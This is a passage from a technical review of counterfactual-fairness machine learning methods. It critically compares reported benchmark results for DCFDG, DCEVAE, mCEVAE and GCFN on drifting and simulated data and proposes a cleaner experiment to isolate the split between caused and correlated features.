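In the birthplace example, such a scoring model would lower the birthplace score $R$ from 1.5 to 0.5 for the person with $A = 1$ and $U_D = 0.5$, as mCEVAE did. The predictor $R + U_D + 2p(R)$ gives 3.46 for the real person and 2.00 for this invented counterpart, so it looks unfair even though it is counterfactually fair under the true equations. The parity predictor $(R - A) + U_D + 1.5$ gives 2.50 for both, so it looks fair, but under the true equations it changes by 1 when race changes.

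This matters most when the data contain features that are only correlated with the attribute. It probably does less harm in the law school data, because both features are test results that race may well influence. On Adult, a method that kept features that are only correlated with the attribute would be penalised for doing what counterfactual fairness allows.

### Data that change over time

Lin and colleagues tested DCFDG, their extension of DCEVAE to drifting data, on three data sets. They divided each into periods, trained on the first half, used the next sixth for validation and tested on the final third.

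The periods in Adult are age bands, so the model learns from younger people and predicts for older ones. The Chicago crime records are ordered by date. FairCircle is simulated. It has 12 periods of 2,000 people, and the typical features of each class move along an arc from one period to the next. The table gives accuracy followed by the total effect of $A$ on the predictions. DIVA handles changing data but does not account for fairness.

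| Method | FairCircle | Adult | Chicago crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA | 69.1%, 0.115 | 68.0%, 0.081 | 56.2%, 0.168 |
| CEVAE | 50.0%, 0.034 | 62.5%, 0.069 | 54.2%, 0.042 |
| mCEVAE | 63.3%, 0.028 | 61.1%, 0.048 | 51.8%, 0.001 |
| DCEVAE | 53.3%, 0.018 | 62.7%, 0.039 | 51.3%, 0.044 |
| DCFDG | 88.7%, 0.012 | 69.9%, 0.022 | 55.9%, 0.001 |

DCFDG has the lowest total effect on all three datasets, tied with mCEVAE on the crime data, and is the most accurate of the fairness methods. But several of the competing methods barely worked. CEVAE's 50% accuracy on FairCircle is no better than chance, since the two classes are equally common, and a method that has learned nothing will show little effect of the sensitive attribute.

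On Adult, DCEVAE and CEVAE also seem to have given nearly everyone the same answer. DCEVAE's accuracy in the six test periods was 61.3%, 60.4%, 59.5%, 60.1%, 64.4% and 71.2%, and it varied by at most 0.15 points between runs. CEVAE's six figures are all within half a point of these. Giving nearly everyone the same answer would explain the close agreement, since each model's accuracy would then be the share of the more common income class in each age band. DCFDG's higher accuracy shows that it learned something from young people that still held for older ones, which is an achievement, though not in fairness.

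FairCircle should have been the best test because its equations are known, but its simulated data contains no effect of the attribute $A$ for a model to remove. Lin and colleagues first draw each person's class, then two features that depend on the class, and finally the attribute, with a probability that depends on the feature they list as caused by it. That feature therefore influences the attribute, which itself influences nothing. As a result, any predictor that does not take $A$ as an input is exactly fair on this data.

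#### Results by period

DCFDG's results worsened over the test periods, which its averages do not show. On Adult, it beat DCEVAE by 11 points in the first period and by 2 points in the fifth, but was 2 points behind in the sixth, which covers the oldest people. Its total effect was 0.002 or less in the first three periods, then rose to 0.030, 0.047 and 0.052. DCEVAE's stayed at 0.038 throughout, so DCFDG was less fair in the last two periods by Lin and colleagues' own measure. Evidently, a fairness penalty applied in training guarantees little for people who differ a lot from those in the training data.

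There is less evidence on how a predictor that simply drops caused features performs when the data change. Su and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison is the most recent of these tests, drew the training and test rows at random from the same records, so their results don't show how a predictor using only non-caused features would do a few years later. It should stay fair as long as the graph still holds, because the lemma doesn't depend on how common each feature is. Its accuracy could still fall, because the relationship between age and income can change even if sex still has no effect on age.

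Su and colleagues varied the algorithm that learned the graph, using two that search the whole graph and one that searches only around the sensitive attribute. Their method's accuracy and fairness were similar with all three. This suggests that the choice of algorithm matters little, though all three used the same records.

#### What the ablations removed

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Lin and colleagues ran two on DCFDG:

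| Version | Adult: accuracy | Adult: total effect | Crime: accuracy | Crime: total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.85% | 0.022 | 55.93% | 0.001 |
| Without the fairness penalty | 72.24% | 0.276 | 54.89% | 0.175 |
| Without "disentanglement" | 71.48% | 0.047 | 54.43% | 0.161 |

Removing the fairness penalty raises the total effect on the Adult dataset more than twelvefold, above that of every method in the comparison, and adds 2.4 points of accuracy. The version without the penalty still has separate hidden factors for the two groups of features, but separate factors alone do not make its predictions fair, because the classifier also takes $A$ as an input.

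For the row without disentanglement, Lin and colleagues removed the separation between information specific to a period and information that stays the same over time. They did not merge $U_D$ and $U_R$ in either ablation, so this row does not test the split between caused and correlated features.

The closest their results come to such a test is a comparison of mCEVAE, which has one hidden factor, with DCEVAE, which has two. On Adult, DCEVAE was 1.6 points more accurate and had a total effect of 0.039, against 0.048 for mCEVAE. The total effect for mCEVAE varied by about 0.025 or more between runs, so that difference is well within the noise. On the crime records, mCEVAE was slightly more accurate and much fairer, with a total effect of 0.001 against 0.044. On FairCircle, it was 10 points more accurate and a little less fair. The comparison is very weak evidence for or against the second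 factor, because the two models also differ in their encoders and in how they enforce independence, and both may have been making near-constant predictions on Adult.

### GCFN against the VAEs

Ma and colleagues compared their generative adversarial method, GCFN, with seven others, including mCEVAE, DCEVAE and ADVAE, a VAE that enforces independence with an adversarial network. To know the true counterfactuals, they took sex, race and state residence from law school records and simulated the rest. College grades and exam scores are an S-shaped function of these three variables in one version of the data and a sine function in the other. The task is to predict a yes/no outcome for 101,570 simulated applicants, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

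They combined accuracy and fairness in a single number, the utility:

$$U_\gamma = \text{accuracy} - \gamma \cdot E\big[(h(R, D) - h(R, D_{A'}))^2\big]$$

The second factor is the squared individual gap, computed from the true counterfactuals, and $\gamma$ is a weight between 0.1 and 1 for how much a decision-maker cares about fairness. GCFN had the highest utility in both versions, by up to about 30%, and its lead generally grew with $\gamma$. Most of the other methods varied a lot between runs on the sine-wave data.

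Of all the tests on methods that generate counterfactuals, this one has the best measure, because it compares each person's generated counterfactual with the true one. Its weakness is that, as in the fully simulated data, the hidden factor behind each score has a variance of only 0.01 and so carries very little information. A method that replaced each woman's scores with those of a typical man of her race and residence would be nearly perfect, so the test barely measures whether a method gives each person the right counterfactual. If anything, this makes the result worse for the VAEs, because they did badly on an easy problem.

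The tuning may also have helped GCFN. Ma and colleagues chose the fairness weight for GCFN, and for one competing method with a similar weight, by searching for the best utility. For mCEVAE, DCEVAE and ADVAE they followed the procedures in earlier papers, which had other goals. The comparison again leaves out a constant guess. A model with an accuracy of 80% and a squared gap of 0.1 has a utility of 0.70 at $\gamma = 1$, which is lower than the utility of a constant guess that is right 72% of the time.

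Ma and colleagues choose not to rank the methods on real records. They show the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the Adult dataset, but measure unfairness with counterfactuals from their own generator. They also show that predictions for men and women become more alike once they add the penalty, and take this as a sign of fairness. But similar distributions of predictions are a sign of demographic parity, which a counterfactually fair model that uses age need not satisfy.

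For COMPAS, they compare GCFN with the official risk score, on predicting who reoffended within two years:

| Measure | COMPAS score | GCFN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| False positive rate | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| False negative rate | 26.9% | 30.3% |

The false positive rate is the share of Black defendants who did not reoffend whom the model rated as high risk. The reduction of almost seven points would matter a great deal to them. But the comparison changes two things at once, because GCFN is designed to be fair and is also a new model trained on these outcomes. Training the same network without the fairness penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

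### An experiment that would isolate the split

None of these tests changes the split between caused and correlated features while keeping everything else the same. The birthplace example could be turned into one. Let $\delta$ be the difference in average birthplace score between the favoured group and the other, which was 1 in the original example. Race still adds 2 to the job score and has no effect on birthplace. The experiment would then go as follows:

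1. Generate data for several values of $\delta$, starting at zero, and store each person's true counterfactual.
2. Train one model with a single hidden factor that is independent of $A$, and one with separate factors $U_D$ and $U_R$ of the same total size. Both get the same networks, fairness penalty and final classifier.
3. Train a third model with two factors but the wrong lists, with birthplace as a caused feature and the job as a non-caused one. If it does as well as the second, the sorting is not what helps.
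4. Run each model with a range of penalty weights, and report accuracy and the individual gap for all of them, next to a constant guess and a predictor that uses only $R$.

The equations imply that if each of the first two models learned its hidden factors perfectly, the one-factor model would be the parity predictor, whose squared error is $1 + (2 + \delta)^2/4$. The two-factor model would predict $R + U_D + 2p(R)$, with $p(R)$ adjusted to the value of $\delta$.

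| $\delta$ | One factor: error | One factor: individual gap | Two factors: error | Two factors: individual gap | Constant guess: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 1 | 1.80 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2 | 1.45 | 0 | 7.00 |

When race and birthplace are uncorrelated, the split makes no difference. As $\delta$ grows, the split should improve both accuracy and fairness. If a real pair of models did not show this pattern, their results would have another cause. Part of the second model's gain in accuracy comes from using birthplace as a stand-in for race, so a report of such an experiment should also include a version with equal weights, $R + U_D + 1$, which has an error of 2 for any $\delta$.

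Two variations would make the test harder. In the first, birthplace also influences the job score, an effect DCEVAE cannot represent. In the second, the job score follows the mirrored model instead of the parallel one. The records would look the same, but the predictions of a predictor that is fair under the parallel model would change by 1.6 on average.
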